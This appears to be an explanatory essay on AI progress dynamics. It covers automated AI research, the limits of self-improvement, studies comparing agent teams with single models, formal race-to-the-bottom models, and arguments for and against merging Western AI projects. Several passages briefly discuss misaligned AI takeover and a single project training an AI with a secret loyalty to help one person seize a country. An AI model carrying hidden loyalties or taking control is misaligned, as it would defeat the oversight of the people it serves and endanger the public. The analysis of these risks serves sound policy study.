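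Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, so readers can't tell which bottlenecks METR considered.

If σ is low, chips would matter more than clever AI researchers in the race between companies. A leader with the best researcher model would gain little from it without running more experiments, and a rival with more chips could catch up. A high σ would favour the company with the best researcher model, at least while it kept the model to itself. If it sold the model, its rivals would get some of the same labour.

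Chips matter even if σ is high, because AI labour runs on them too. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users used as much as $23,000. If two companies have equally good AI and one has twice as many chips, it can run twice as many agents and twice as many experiments.

### Learning that needs the outside economy

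Faster AI research might not make an AI good at everything else. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that an isolated company would soon run short of problems to learn from. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. A company that improved its AI against its own tests might see scores rise sharply while the AI learned little that was useful elsewhere.

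Reed starts by noting that AI is much better at some tasks than others. A model can outscore law graduates on the bar exam and still be unable to work as a lawyer, because it has had much more practice at exams than at legal work. Developers now add many abilities one at a time by building practice environments, in which a model can attempt a task and get a score. Mechanize, which builds these environments, describes an engineer spending about a week on each one to fix a single weakness.

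The internet contains the finished work of programmers, which is code, but for most other jobs it contains only descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to learning chess from commentary without seeing a game. Nobody has published a record of thousands of company founders raising money, with every conversation and its result. Reed also doubts that any AI company has much data on which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most.

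He concludes that companies will have to put AI to work throughout the economy to collect what it needs to learn. This takes time and depends on other people. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has a similar idea, a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" in which copies of an AI learn different jobs and pool what they have learned.

A common reply is that AI could learn from much less data. People can learn a new job in months, so a better algorithm might too. Reed answers that no algorithm can learn from records that don't exist, and that past gains in efficiency seem to have come largely from better data. This is a good answer if a company has no outside data, but it could get some by paying a few hundred salespeople or engineers to work alongside its AI. It would need fewer of them if the AI learned more efficiently.

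A company might also simulate the missing experience. Reed says that Claude can write persuasively about the card game Dominion but doesn't play it very well. Simulation could work there because the game has fixed rules, so a program could play against itself millions of times, as AlphaGo did with Go. Nobody can write down equally complete rules for what voters or investors will want. Reed argues, following the economist Friedrich Hayek, that some of this information doesn't exist until people make their choices.

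A simulated task also needs a reliable way to judge success. Automatic checks are unusually good in programming, yet Reed reports that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted in one popular test. An AI researcher that couldn't see the maintainers' decisions might spend months raising scores without producing better solutions.

The strongest objection to Reed's argument is that an AI able to learn on the job as quickly as a capable new employee wouldn't need to know every job before it was released. A company could perfect the learning method in private, then release an AI that learned the rest within weeks. Reed doubts that researchers could tell a good learning method from a bad one without testing it on a wide range of real problems. But an AI company has real problems in accounting, hiring, law and running data centres, and it could reserve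 some of them as tests. It is hard to know in advance whether they are varied enough.

A company has plenty of practice data for AI research, because every experiment produces a result and the company can see from every finished model whether its changes worked. Reed's argument is therefore compatible with one company pulling far ahead in AI research, programming and other work that software can check, while its AI remains poor at running a factory. Whether such a narrow lead would matter depends on what the company could do with it, but having an AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, for example, could matter a great deal.

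If AI does need outside experience, that could strengthen or weaken the leading company. The company with the most customers can collect the most experience, as in Drexler's example of self-driving cars. Reed suggests that developers might take over whole industries, one at a time, to get their data. But hospitals, manufacturers and armies own much of what AI needs to learn from, and they can sell it to several developers or refuse to share it. A company also has to let people use its models to learn from those users, which gives rivals a chance to distil the models.

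### Self-improvement with losses

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in 2026 that AI's self-improvement would be "lossy". He accepts that models are becoming central to building their successors, but expects friction to use up much of the gain. He argues that the research AI can automate is fairly narrow, that adding parallel agents helps less and less, and that companies still have to divide scarce computing power among competing teams. The Next Web describes an example of friction at Anthropic, where human code review became a constraint once Claude was writing so much of the code.

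Automated AI research can still speed up a great deal when each generation of models brings a smaller gain than the last. Suppose the first generation makes research 50 per cent faster, the second makes it a further 40 per cent faster, and each later gain is four-fifths as large as the one before. Research speed would level off at about nine times the original. If every generation instead brought a 50 per cent gain, research would be about 58 times as fast after ten generations and would keep getting faster.

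Losses of this kind also help companies that are behind. A leader one generation ahead of a rival on the same path does research 50 per cent faster than the rival after the first generation, but only about 20 per cent faster after the fifth. To stay far ahead, the leader would need to lose less than its rivals at each step, perhaps by reviewing its agents' work more quickly or giving them more chips.

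## Whether teams of specialised systems beat one general model

A company that automates its research can give a job to one strong model or divide it among many agents. If dividing the work brings large gains, advanced AI will tend to be a collection of systems, as Drexler expects. If the gains are small, a better general model will usually beat a better-organised team, and rivals who combine weaker models will be less of a threat to the company that trains the best one.

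### Four kinds of specialisation

"Specialisation" in AI covers four arrangements. A single model can contain parts that process different inputs. A developer can run copies of one model in different roles, telling one to plan a program, another to write it and another to test it. Developers can also train separate models for separate jobs, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaFold 2. Finally, agents with different owners can deal with one another, as when a traveller's assistant books a room through a hotel's agent.

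Specialisation inside one model usually takes the form of a mixture of experts. The model contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few at a time.

1. A small network called the router scores every expert for the piece of text that the model is processing.
2. The model runs the highest-scoring experts, perhaps 2 out of 64, and skips the rest.
3. It adds up their results, giving more weight to the experts with higher scores.
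4. The total goes on to the next layer of the network, which may have its own router and experts.

Training adjusts the router and the experts together. The router may send nearly everything to the few experts that happened to improve first, so developers usually push it to spread the work more evenly. A layer that runs two of its 64 equally sized experts does about 1/32 of the computation needed to run them all, but the computer still has to store all 64.

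Developers don't assign subjects to the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, so there may be no expert for chemistry or French. A customer also can't buy an expert separately, because it works only inside its own network.

### Where teams helped and where they hurt

The broadest controlled comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), mainly tested copies of one model in different roles. It covered 260 combinations of model, task type and way of organising agents. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the newest were from the generation of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

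Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents never communicated, and a program joined their answers together. A centralised team had an orchestrator that assigned the work and checked it. In a decentralised team, the agents debated, and a hybrid team had both an orchestrator and some direct discussion between agents. Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same total reasoning budget, so each team member could do less reasoning than an agent working alone.

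| Task | Single agent's success rate | Change with the best kind of team | Change with the worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing companies' finances | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Routine office work | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Jobs on a computer's command line | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

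The best teams raised success in finance from 35 to 63 per cent. Success fell by only 0.3 per cent in relative terms when averaged over all tasks and teams.

The finance tasks split naturally. One agent could read the news, another could read company filings and a third could study operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a stone wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the blocks into place and crafting the wall. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, and it used much of its budget on messages about things any agent could see immediately.

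Teams also tended to stop helping once a single agent could do more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a simple model of how discussion can make agents that are already good less accurate. Suppose that in each round agents correct 30 per cent of their wrong answers but abandon 10 per cent of their right ones. Agents that start at 60 per cent right improve to 66 per cent after one round, while those that start at 90 per cent fall to 84 per cent. With more rounds, both groups approach 75 per cent.

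Teams may remain useful as models improve, even if the 45 per cent threshold holds. A better model does more of today's tasks alone, but people then give it harder jobs, on which it may again fail more than half the time. A low success rate doesn't by itself make a team worthwhile, as the command-line tasks show. The threshold is also based on only six types of task, and for two of them Kim and colleagues used just 20 examples.

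The study reports that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralised teams by a factor of 4.4. These are estimates of the extra work caused by coordination failures, not of the increase in wrong answers. Independent teams failed on 63 per cent of tasks and single agents on 53 per cent, so the teams failed about 1.2 times as often.

Checking by an orchestrator cut the rate at which agents overlooked something already established to 8 per cent, from between 16 and 25 per cent. But letting agents also talk directly to one another led to other mistakes. In these hybrid teams, agents misunderstood one another or clashed over tasks at a rate of 12.4 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent in centralised teams, which had only the orchestrator.

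### Better organisation or more computing power

Anthropic got a larger gain from a team in 2025, but it didn't hold the budget fixed. *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent running Claude Opus 4, which plans a search and sends out several agents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. On the company's internal test, the team did 90.2 per cent better than Opus 4 alone. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the search and found them, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

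A single agent used about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a team used about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as the single agent. In a separate analysis of a web-browsing test, Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Much of the team's gain may have come simply from using more tokens.

A fairer comparison lets the single model use more computation too, for example by answering the same question several times and taking the most common answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives an example from 2025 work by Choi and colleagues in which voting beat debate. A single model was right 67.0 per cent of the time, five copies that debated were right 71.5 per cent of the time, and a vote among the five copies before they debated was right 74.7 per cent of the time.

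Teams that beat a single answer often lose that advantage when compared with a sampled baseline, such as a vote. Across nine published studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found 123 comparisons where a team beat a single answer and such a baseline was also available. The team's advantage disappeared against the baseline in 53 of them. Teams did 4.2 percentage points worse on average than baselines that used repeated samples or a matched budget. The nine studies appear to include the one by Kim and colleagues, so these results are only partly independent of theirs.

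Tran and Kiela (2026) argue in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* that, in theory, a single agent would do at least as well as a team if it had all the text the team was working from and used it perfectly. Agents in a team learn from one another through messages, and a message can't contain more information about the answer than the text its writer was working from.

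One study gave single agents and teams equal thinking budgets to answer questions that require linking several facts. The single agent was the best, or statistically level with the best, at every budget except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning. The margins were sometimes slim, and with 500 thinking tokens the single agent averaged 39.0 per cent and the best type of team 38.0 per cent.

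Real models, however, overlook things when the text is long or cluttered, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive in those cases. A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, so a single agent may be unable to make good use of extra computation. For a search through thousands of documents, a team may be the most practical way to use it.

### Teams that write software

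Programming is a harder test of teamwork than web search, because one agent's change can break another's work. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined more than 1,600 records of agent teams doing programming, mathematics and general tasks. They identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of results. Their models included GPT-4 and Claude 3, which are now old. A catalogue of team failures also can't show how often a single agent would have failed at the same tasks.

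Coordination problems still appear in 2026 experiments. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), a single agent that knew every requirement passed 98 per cent of a set of tasks with contradictory requirements, while agents that worked in parallel, each knowing only its own requirement, passed 38 per cent. Both had the tests used to judge their work, so the parallel agents could see that something was wrong, but they still couldn't agree on a solution. Taking turns restored performance, but a company with thousands of agents can't have them all work one at a time.

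Other 2026 results are more favourable to teams. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rebuild 200 programs without seeing the original code. The agents could only run each program and read its documentation. Teams did better than single agents but cost three to seven times as much. They didn't give a single agent the same budget as a team, so their results don't contradict the studies that matched budgets.

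The team's performance and cost depended heavily on which tasks the lead delegated. A strong lead that used workers only to explore the program and plan, then wrote the code itself, did as well as one that delegated every stage, at half the cost. A strong lead with 16 cheap models as planners came within 1.4 points of a five-agent team that used only strong models, and cost 70 per cent less. When cheap models wrote code, the team did worse than the lead alone.

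Planning was probably so valuable because the agents had to discover what each program did. In a smaller test, where the agents received an outline of the program, help with coding was more valuable. Extra planners kept finding new information even in the largest teams, but adding programmers beyond four mostly gave the lead more code to combine.

Samway and colleagues found that the lead model's ability largely determined how well a team did. Kim and colleagues found the opposite in web search, where strong workers mattered more than a strong lead. The difference may come from who does the decisive work. In a web search the workers find the answers, whereas in the most efficient coding teams the lead wrote the program. A company therefore can't assume that its strongest model should be the lead.

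### When dividing a job pays

Suppose one agent would need 100 minutes for a job. With *n* agents, the job takes

*S* + *P*/*n* + *h* × *n*

minutes. *S* is the work that only one agent can do at a time, *P* is the work that agents can share, and *h* is the time the lead spends briefing each agent and merging its results. A single agent has no briefing or merging to do, so it takes *S* + *P*, which is 100 minutes.

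Collecting the same facts about many companies is easy to divide into separate tasks, so let *S* be 5, *P* be 95 and *h* be 1. Reworking a program whose parts all depend on one another is not, so let *S* be 60, *P* be 40 and *h* be 5. In both cases, total work is 100 minutes plus the time the lead spends coordinating.

| Agents | Company facts: time taken | Company facts: total work | Linked program: time taken | Linked program: total work |
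|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 55 | 102 | 90 | 110 |
| 4 | 33 | 104 | 90 | 120 |
| 8 | 25 | 108 | 105 | 140 |
| 16 | 27 | 116 | 143 | 180 |

The time is shortest when *n* is about √(*P*/*h*), which means ten agents for the company facts and three for the program. Ten agents collect the facts in about a quarter of the time one agent would take, with 10 per cent more work. Three agents finish the program only 12 per cent sooner than one, with 15 per cent more work, and eight agents would take longer than one.

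Even if coordination took no time, the program would still take at least 60 minutes, because the part of a job that agents can't share limits the gain from adding more of them. This is Amdahl's law. Engineers use it for computers with many processors, and *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) applies it to agents.

The formula assumes that each agent deals only with the lead. If every agent had to talk to every other, 16 agents would form 120 pairs. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) found that coding agents did most of this all-to-all communication in an opening round of introductions. Each then kept in touch with roughly two to five others, and the growth in messages levelled off between 8 and 16 agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that when agents built applications, token use per agent was lowest with around eight agents, although total use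 kept rising.

A team of agents can be faster or slower than a single agent. Anthropic cut the time for complex searches by up to 90 per cent by running agents and their tools in parallel. The teams that Samway and colleagues compared most closely took between 1.4 and 3.8 times as long as a single agent because, although they divided the work, they also did much more of it. A slower team is worth using if its better result justifies the extra money and time.

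### General models and specialist tools

Copies of one model can divide a job even when they all have the same skills. This does not mean that separately trained specialists will stay in use, and general language models have already replaced them for many tasks.

A general model doesn't have to learn everything a specialised system can do if it can use that system when necessary. To predict a protein's shape, for example, it could run AlphaFold 2. Better general models could even increase demand for specialised tools, because people who lack the training to use them could ask a general model to do it.

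Specialised systems are also more likely to last where they have something a general model can't easily get. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that dividing work among agents is easiest to defend when the agents really differ, for example in their models, sensors, permissions or owners. A model trained on a hospital's private scans may remain useful even if a general model is better at medicine overall.

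Kim and colleagues tested 13 combinations of stronger and weaker models on a web-search test. Mixed teams with an orchestrator scored 12.6 percentage points lower than teams of only strong models, while mixed teams that debated scored 2 points higher. But all the models were general ones, so the experiment doesn't test what specialised training adds.

### A theoretical case for many agents

In *Position*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that systems of agents are a better route to AGI than enlarging a single model. Their first argument is that a single set of weights has to compromise. If the best weights for medicine differ from the best weights for law, one model trained on both will be slightly wrong for each, whereas two specialised models can each have the best weights for their field.

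Their second argument concerns how much data a model needs. Suppose the world contains *K* kinds of task, and that *D* independent quantities matter across all of them but no single kind depends on more than *d*. With *N* training examples, they estimate that the error of a team of specialists, divided by the error of a single model, is about

*K* × *N*^(1/*D* − 1/*d*)

With ten kinds of task, a trillion examples, *D* = 20 and *d* = 5, the team makes about one-sixth as much error as the general model. With 100 kinds of task, it makes about 1.6 times as much, because the formula adds up the errors of all the specialists. The team would need more data to beat the general model in that case.

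The calculation assumes that tasks divide perfectly and that a router always sends each one to the right specialist. This leaves out the hardest part of running a team, working out what a job requires and who should do it. The calculation also assumes that a single model has to learn about all 20 quantities together and can't discover that each kind of task depends on only a few, though large neural networks may be able to. They can also apply what they learn in one subject to another, an advantage that separate specialists would lose.

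A mixture-of-experts model also sends different inputs to different parts, so the advantage of routing gives little reason to prefer separate agents. Liao and colleagues do discuss the connection between the two. The experiments with equal budgets don't refute their argument, which is about differently trained agents, because most of the teams tested were copies of one model. A better test would compare a general model with a set of specialists that has the same total budget for training and running, and would include the router's mistakes in the specialists' results.

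### What these experiments leave out about ownership

Anthropic built its team of research agents entirely from its own models. The main coding teams that Samway and colleagues tested used only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, and Kim and colleagues controlled all the agents in their study. When such a team beats a single agent, the result shows how one project might organise its systems, but not whether many projects will share the lead in AI development.

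The cost of running a team could favour either large or small companies. If a team wins by spending several times as much, the company with the most computing power benefits most. But a team can get part of the gain with cheap workers. In the coding tests, a team with a strong lead and cheap planners achieved 47.5 per cent of an all-strong team's improvement for 13.9 per cent of the extra cost. A small company could buy access to one strong model and use open-weight models as workers, but it would then depend on the strong model's seller.

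Separate owners matter more when each has information that the others lack. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if every agent has the same evidence, their messages can't add information about the answer. If each has a different piece, messages can add a great deal, but only if the agents share the pieces and combine them correctly. In an experiment with an open-weight model, agents with separate pieces of evidence debated a question with four possible answers and did worse than random guessing.

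In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each user an agent, which is closer to a world of separate owners. In one environment, researchers' agents shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, while one Opus 5 agent serving everyone achieved 64 per cent. As teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents grew from four members to sixteen, the share that did anything at all fell from 66 to 10 per cent.

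The single coordinator did better than the teams in all four environments, but giving the teams better instructions could reverse the result. In a simulated clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to book urgent patients the same day, to act on relevant information from any caller and to finish the booking before ending the call. The Opus 5 teams' success rate rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the coordinator's 84.3 per cent.

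These agents had different users, but the same researchers ran them all. Real owners might hide information, charge for it or refuse to deal with a competitor. They might also refuse to give one coordinator access to all their data. A network of separate agents could then be the only option, even if a single agent would do the job better.

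## Whether development should be concentrated or spread out

A government could concentrate AI development by merging competing companies, or spread it out by making the leading one share its models. Which would be better is a separate question from how AI will develop without intervention. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares one merged project with several for the United States and its allies, considering racing, theft and the concentration of power. Forethought calls the paper a rough research note, and its conclusion is tentative.

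### Racing

Competition gives developers a reason to hurry, which may lead them to neglect safety. A merger would remove domestic rivals, but Forethought expects this to help less than it seems. Teams inside one project can still race each other, and regulation might slow separate companies enough without a merger. Competition can also improve safety. Companies look for faults in their rivals' systems, publish safety research to seem responsible, and make safer products if customers want them and can tell which ones are safer.

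Concentrating American AI development could help or hurt in the race with China. Pooling American chips would speed up the American project, and a larger lead over China would leave it more time to pause once AI reached human level. But China might pool its own chips in response, or blockade Taiwan. A merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and might produce fewer new ideas. A government that had presented the merger as the way to beat China might also find it hard to pause, even when it was ahead.

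Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a mathematical model of haste. It has four main assumptions:

- There are *n* teams. Each has a random capability between 0 and μ (mu), and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first AI and the race ends.
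- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The enmity *e* is 1 if losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Full precautions cost a team one point of score, so skill matters more than risk-taking when μ is large.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also makes its AI more dangerous, but that matters only if the team wins, which has a probability of 1/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

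*s* = μ/(*e* × *n*)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team's own recklessness is less likely to matter.

Knowledge of capabilities usually raises the chance of disaster. A team that knows only its own capability takes fewer precautions the weaker it is. If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest always wins, but it can take precautions only up to its margin over the runner-up. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.2 points ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. The formulas give these overall chances of disaster when *e* is 1.

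| What teams know | 2 teams, μ = 2 | 5 teams, μ = 2 | 2 teams, μ = 4 | 5 teams, μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 8% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

However, extra teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one. With *e* at 0.5 and μ at 5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent. If skill and enmity both matter little, teams that know every team's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

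Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge and building trust between the remaining teams. The leading companies of late 2026 are within a few months of one another and can see one another's test scores, a situation that resembles the last row of the table.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, changed who can cause the disaster and found instead that two developers are more dangerous than either one or three or more. In his model, every developer ends up with an AI, the least restrained one sets the risk for all of them, and a stronger AI has a better chance of winning the prize. Recklessness therefore endangers a developer whether or not it wins. Adding rivals doesn't reduce that danger, but it makes recklessness less rewarding, because a slight advantage is less likely to decide a contest among ten developers than a contest between two.

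The pressure to loosen safeguards in this model is proportional to

(*N* − 1) × π / (*N* × (*N* + π))

where *N* is the number of rivals and π is the value of winning compared with the loss from a catastrophe. If π is 0.1, five rivals feel about two-thirds of the pressure that two feel. If π is 10, five feel about 28 per cent more than two, so the result holds only for developers who fear catastrophe more than they want to win. Polborn also finds that the most reckless player determines how much restraint the whole group can sustain. If a small technical advantage is decisive enough, everyone abandons restraint, however little they value winning.

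In a later model by Polborn and two political economists at the University of Chicago, more firms do increase the danger (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*). Firms divide their resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same total among more firms moves resources towards speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI would, on average, leave the winner worse off too.

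In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains why a firm would join the race despite the risk. A catastrophe would hit the firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. As an invented example, suppose AGI has a 60 per cent chance of causing a disaster in which everyone loses 100, and otherwise the winner gains 100. Winning is then worth −20 on average. If four rivals will build AGI anyway, a firm that stays out can expect −60, while one that joins as an equal fifth without changing the risk can expect −52. All five would be better off if nobody raced, because each would then get 0.

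In the same model, limiting access to chips can increase risk when there are few firms. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few firms, each can spend part of the extra on safety, and the risk falls. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore see some merit in having fewer firms with more money. They also find that if one firm can credibly commit to going slower, its rivals should slow down too.

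In both of Polborn's models, one developer is better than two. They differ on whether a regulator should worry when a fourth company enters a market of three. Which model applies depends on details nobody has measured, such as how decisive a small lead would be. None of these models includes a lone developer's power over everyone else in its calculation of disaster risk.

### Theft

A single project has fewer security systems that can fail and a larger budget, and the government would probably protect it better. A thief who wants a model's weights also has to succeed only once. If four projects each run an independent 5 per cent risk of theft in a year, there is a 19 per cent chance that at least one of them loses its weights.

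But a merged project would be a more valuable target, and Forethought expects attackers to try harder and start earlier, perhaps before the project's defences were ready. Some weaknesses grow with the number of staff and buildings, so a very large project could be more exposed than several small ones. Instead of merging companies' projects, the government could protect several companies or require them to protect themselves. Forethought concludes that a merger would do more to keep weights from criminals and small states than from China, which would have the skill and a stronger motive to steal them.

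Keeping dangerous capabilities in few hands can give everyone else time to prepare. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that US security agencies and eight technology companies urged a rapid move to new forms of encryption after recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. He thinks some new AI capabilities could have terrifying consequences if closed American models didn't have a large lead. This is a good argument for delaying the release of some open-weight models, but a weaker one for a single project, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the eight companies.

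### Power

Forethought's main objection to a merger is that a single project would have far more power than any one of several projects would. It would have more resources and no rivals with the expertise to expose its misconduct. It would also be closer to the government, because a president dealing with four companies could not be as deeply involved in each. A single project could more easily train an AI with a secret loyalty to one person, who could then use it to seize control of the country.

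People outside the project would probably also lose access to the best models. Companies that compete have to sell good models cheaply and soon or lose customers to their rivals, whereas a monopoly can keep its best models to itself. A government could write rules against this, for example by letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, but a very powerful project might ignore the rules or get them repealed.

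In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, the technologist Ramez Naam (2026) makes the broader case for many developers. He contrasts a world with one extremely powerful AI, controlled by whichever trustworthy people built it first, with one where almost everyone has access to capable AIs. He accepts that the second world would have accidents and malicious uses, as happened with earlier technologies, but expects it to be more resilient and better at spreading the benefits. He argues that the burden of proof falls on those who favour a single AI, because their fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments, while concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century.

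A reader of Naam's essay replied that diversity isn't always good, and asked him to imagine a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Naam's evidence about tyranny is much better than anyone's evidence about runaway AI. But societies recovered and learned from accidents with earlier technologies, and the people he disagrees with doubt that they would do so with AI. He also leaves out the present arrangement, in which a few companies compete to build the best models and nobody else has equal access.

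*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading out the physical inputs as well, by placing data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain in several democratic countries. Even a single developer would then depend on places its own government doesn't control.

Some critics suspect that companies talk about danger to persuade governments that only a few large firms can be trusted with AI. Alexander (2026) replies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* with a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company ties. More than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The survey is good evidence that the fear is widespread and sincere, but companies can still profit from rules they sincerely support.

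### Weighing takeover against tyranny

*Alignment* means making an AI's goals match what people want. If it fails badly, who owns the AI matters less, because the owner doesn't control it. People who expect alignment to succeed therefore have more reason to worry about who owns the AI. The online essay *Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI* describes how its author once dismissed worries about centralised power by assuming that humans wouldn't control AGI and that centralised power was fairly safe.

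Whether merging AI projects is worthwhile can depend on how likely AI is to take over without the merger. As an invented example, suppose a merger would cut the chance of takeover by a third but raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship, if people do keep control of AI, from 5 to 15 per cent. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the merger is worthwhile when the original chance of takeover is above about 26 per cent, and harmful when it is below.

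Forethought's best guess is that merging the Western projects would be bad on balance. It puts the risk of disaster from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, and doubts that a merger would reduce that risk much, because China would speed up. It lists several ways it could be wrong, such as governments failing to regulate several companies or China lacking the chips to speed up. It is more confident that a well-designed version of either arrangement would be much better than a badly designed version of the other.

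It also rejects the claim that a merger is bound to happen. Rising costs will reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. If training costs $100 billion and the market is worth $250 billion, two companies can split the market and both make money. Governments can also work closely with several companies through contracts, as they do with arms manufacturers.

### Should careful developers race to stay ahead?

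In autumn 2026 this became a dispute about what AI companies and their staff should do. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, criticised a position he called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Its supporters want companies that fear AI to stop building it, and their employees to resign, even if others carry on. According to *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alexander's first choice is a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but he doubts it will happen, so he wants to keep the fallback, Plan C, in good order.

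Under Plan C, companies that take alignment seriously widen their lead over those that don't. They agree to pause near the point where AI becomes extremely dangerous, and use their lead to make one AI as safe as they can. They release it just before the others catch up.

The first argument for this plan is that safety takes money and time. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by Mechanize, argues that only a company with a lead and some market power can afford to monitor its models thoroughly or to delay when something looks risky. If the leaders stopped now, less careful companies would catch up. Extra time may also be most valuable late in AI development. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a thought experiment in which the last century's inventions arrive ten times as fast and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took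 part in the negotiations, thought a decision made in 24 hours would have been much riskier.

But racing for a lead also leaves less time to prepare. Suppose a careful company is 24 months from a dangerous AI and a careless one is 26 months away. The careful company speeds up and gets there in 18 months, and the careless one copies some of its methods and gets there in 22. The lead has doubled to four months, but the careless company's AI arrives four months sooner. The careful company gains two more months to study a nearly superhuman AI, while everyone loses six months of ordinary preparation before that AI exists. In this case, Plan C makes sense only if the two extra months of study are worth more than the six months of preparation.

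Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects on moral grounds in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. A side's plan to win because it is the good side fails this test, since most sides in most conflicts believe they are the good one. He considers Plan C much the same in practice as the openly nationalist argument that America must build powerful AI first.

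He also has a practical objection, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026). If several careful companies follow Plan C, each may see the others' speed or weaker safeguards as a threat, and they end up racing one another. The race models support this objection. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team with good intentions still cuts its precautions if it thinks a rival's success would be nearly as bad as a disaster, and a company convinced that only it can be trusted is likely to think that.

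Alexander answered that he too prefers a pause by everyone, or failing that by the careful companies, and accepts that the careful ones might not manage it. But he rejects surrender when bargaining fails. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes his comparisons with war. Alexander thinks war is evil, but he wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender or its arms makers to stop supplying it. Pace replies with a comparison in which drug cartels in Mexico are arming to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow it first, promising to restore democracy later. He thinks the government should arrest both groups.

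These comparisons differ mainly in whether anyone can stop both sides. Nobody could simply order Russia and Ukraine to disarm, but in Pace's story the Mexican government has the power to make arrests. Pace's comparison fits better if governments can restrain every leading AI developer, and Alexander's fits better if they can't. There are also choices between racing and surrender. One is for a company to pause alone and resume if the others don't follow, which Irving (2026) favours in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*.

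Buterin would prefer to spread defensive tools widely, so that nobody gains a decisive advantage. He also suggests physically splitting a model's weights between countries, so that no single organisation holds them all. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports his complaint that plans to share the wealth from AI tend to favour the company's own country and give people elsewhere no enforceable claim. He is also sympathetic to open-weight developers. Weights that anyone can download can't be split up, so the two approaches would have to apply to different models.

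### If every developer's AI is misaligned

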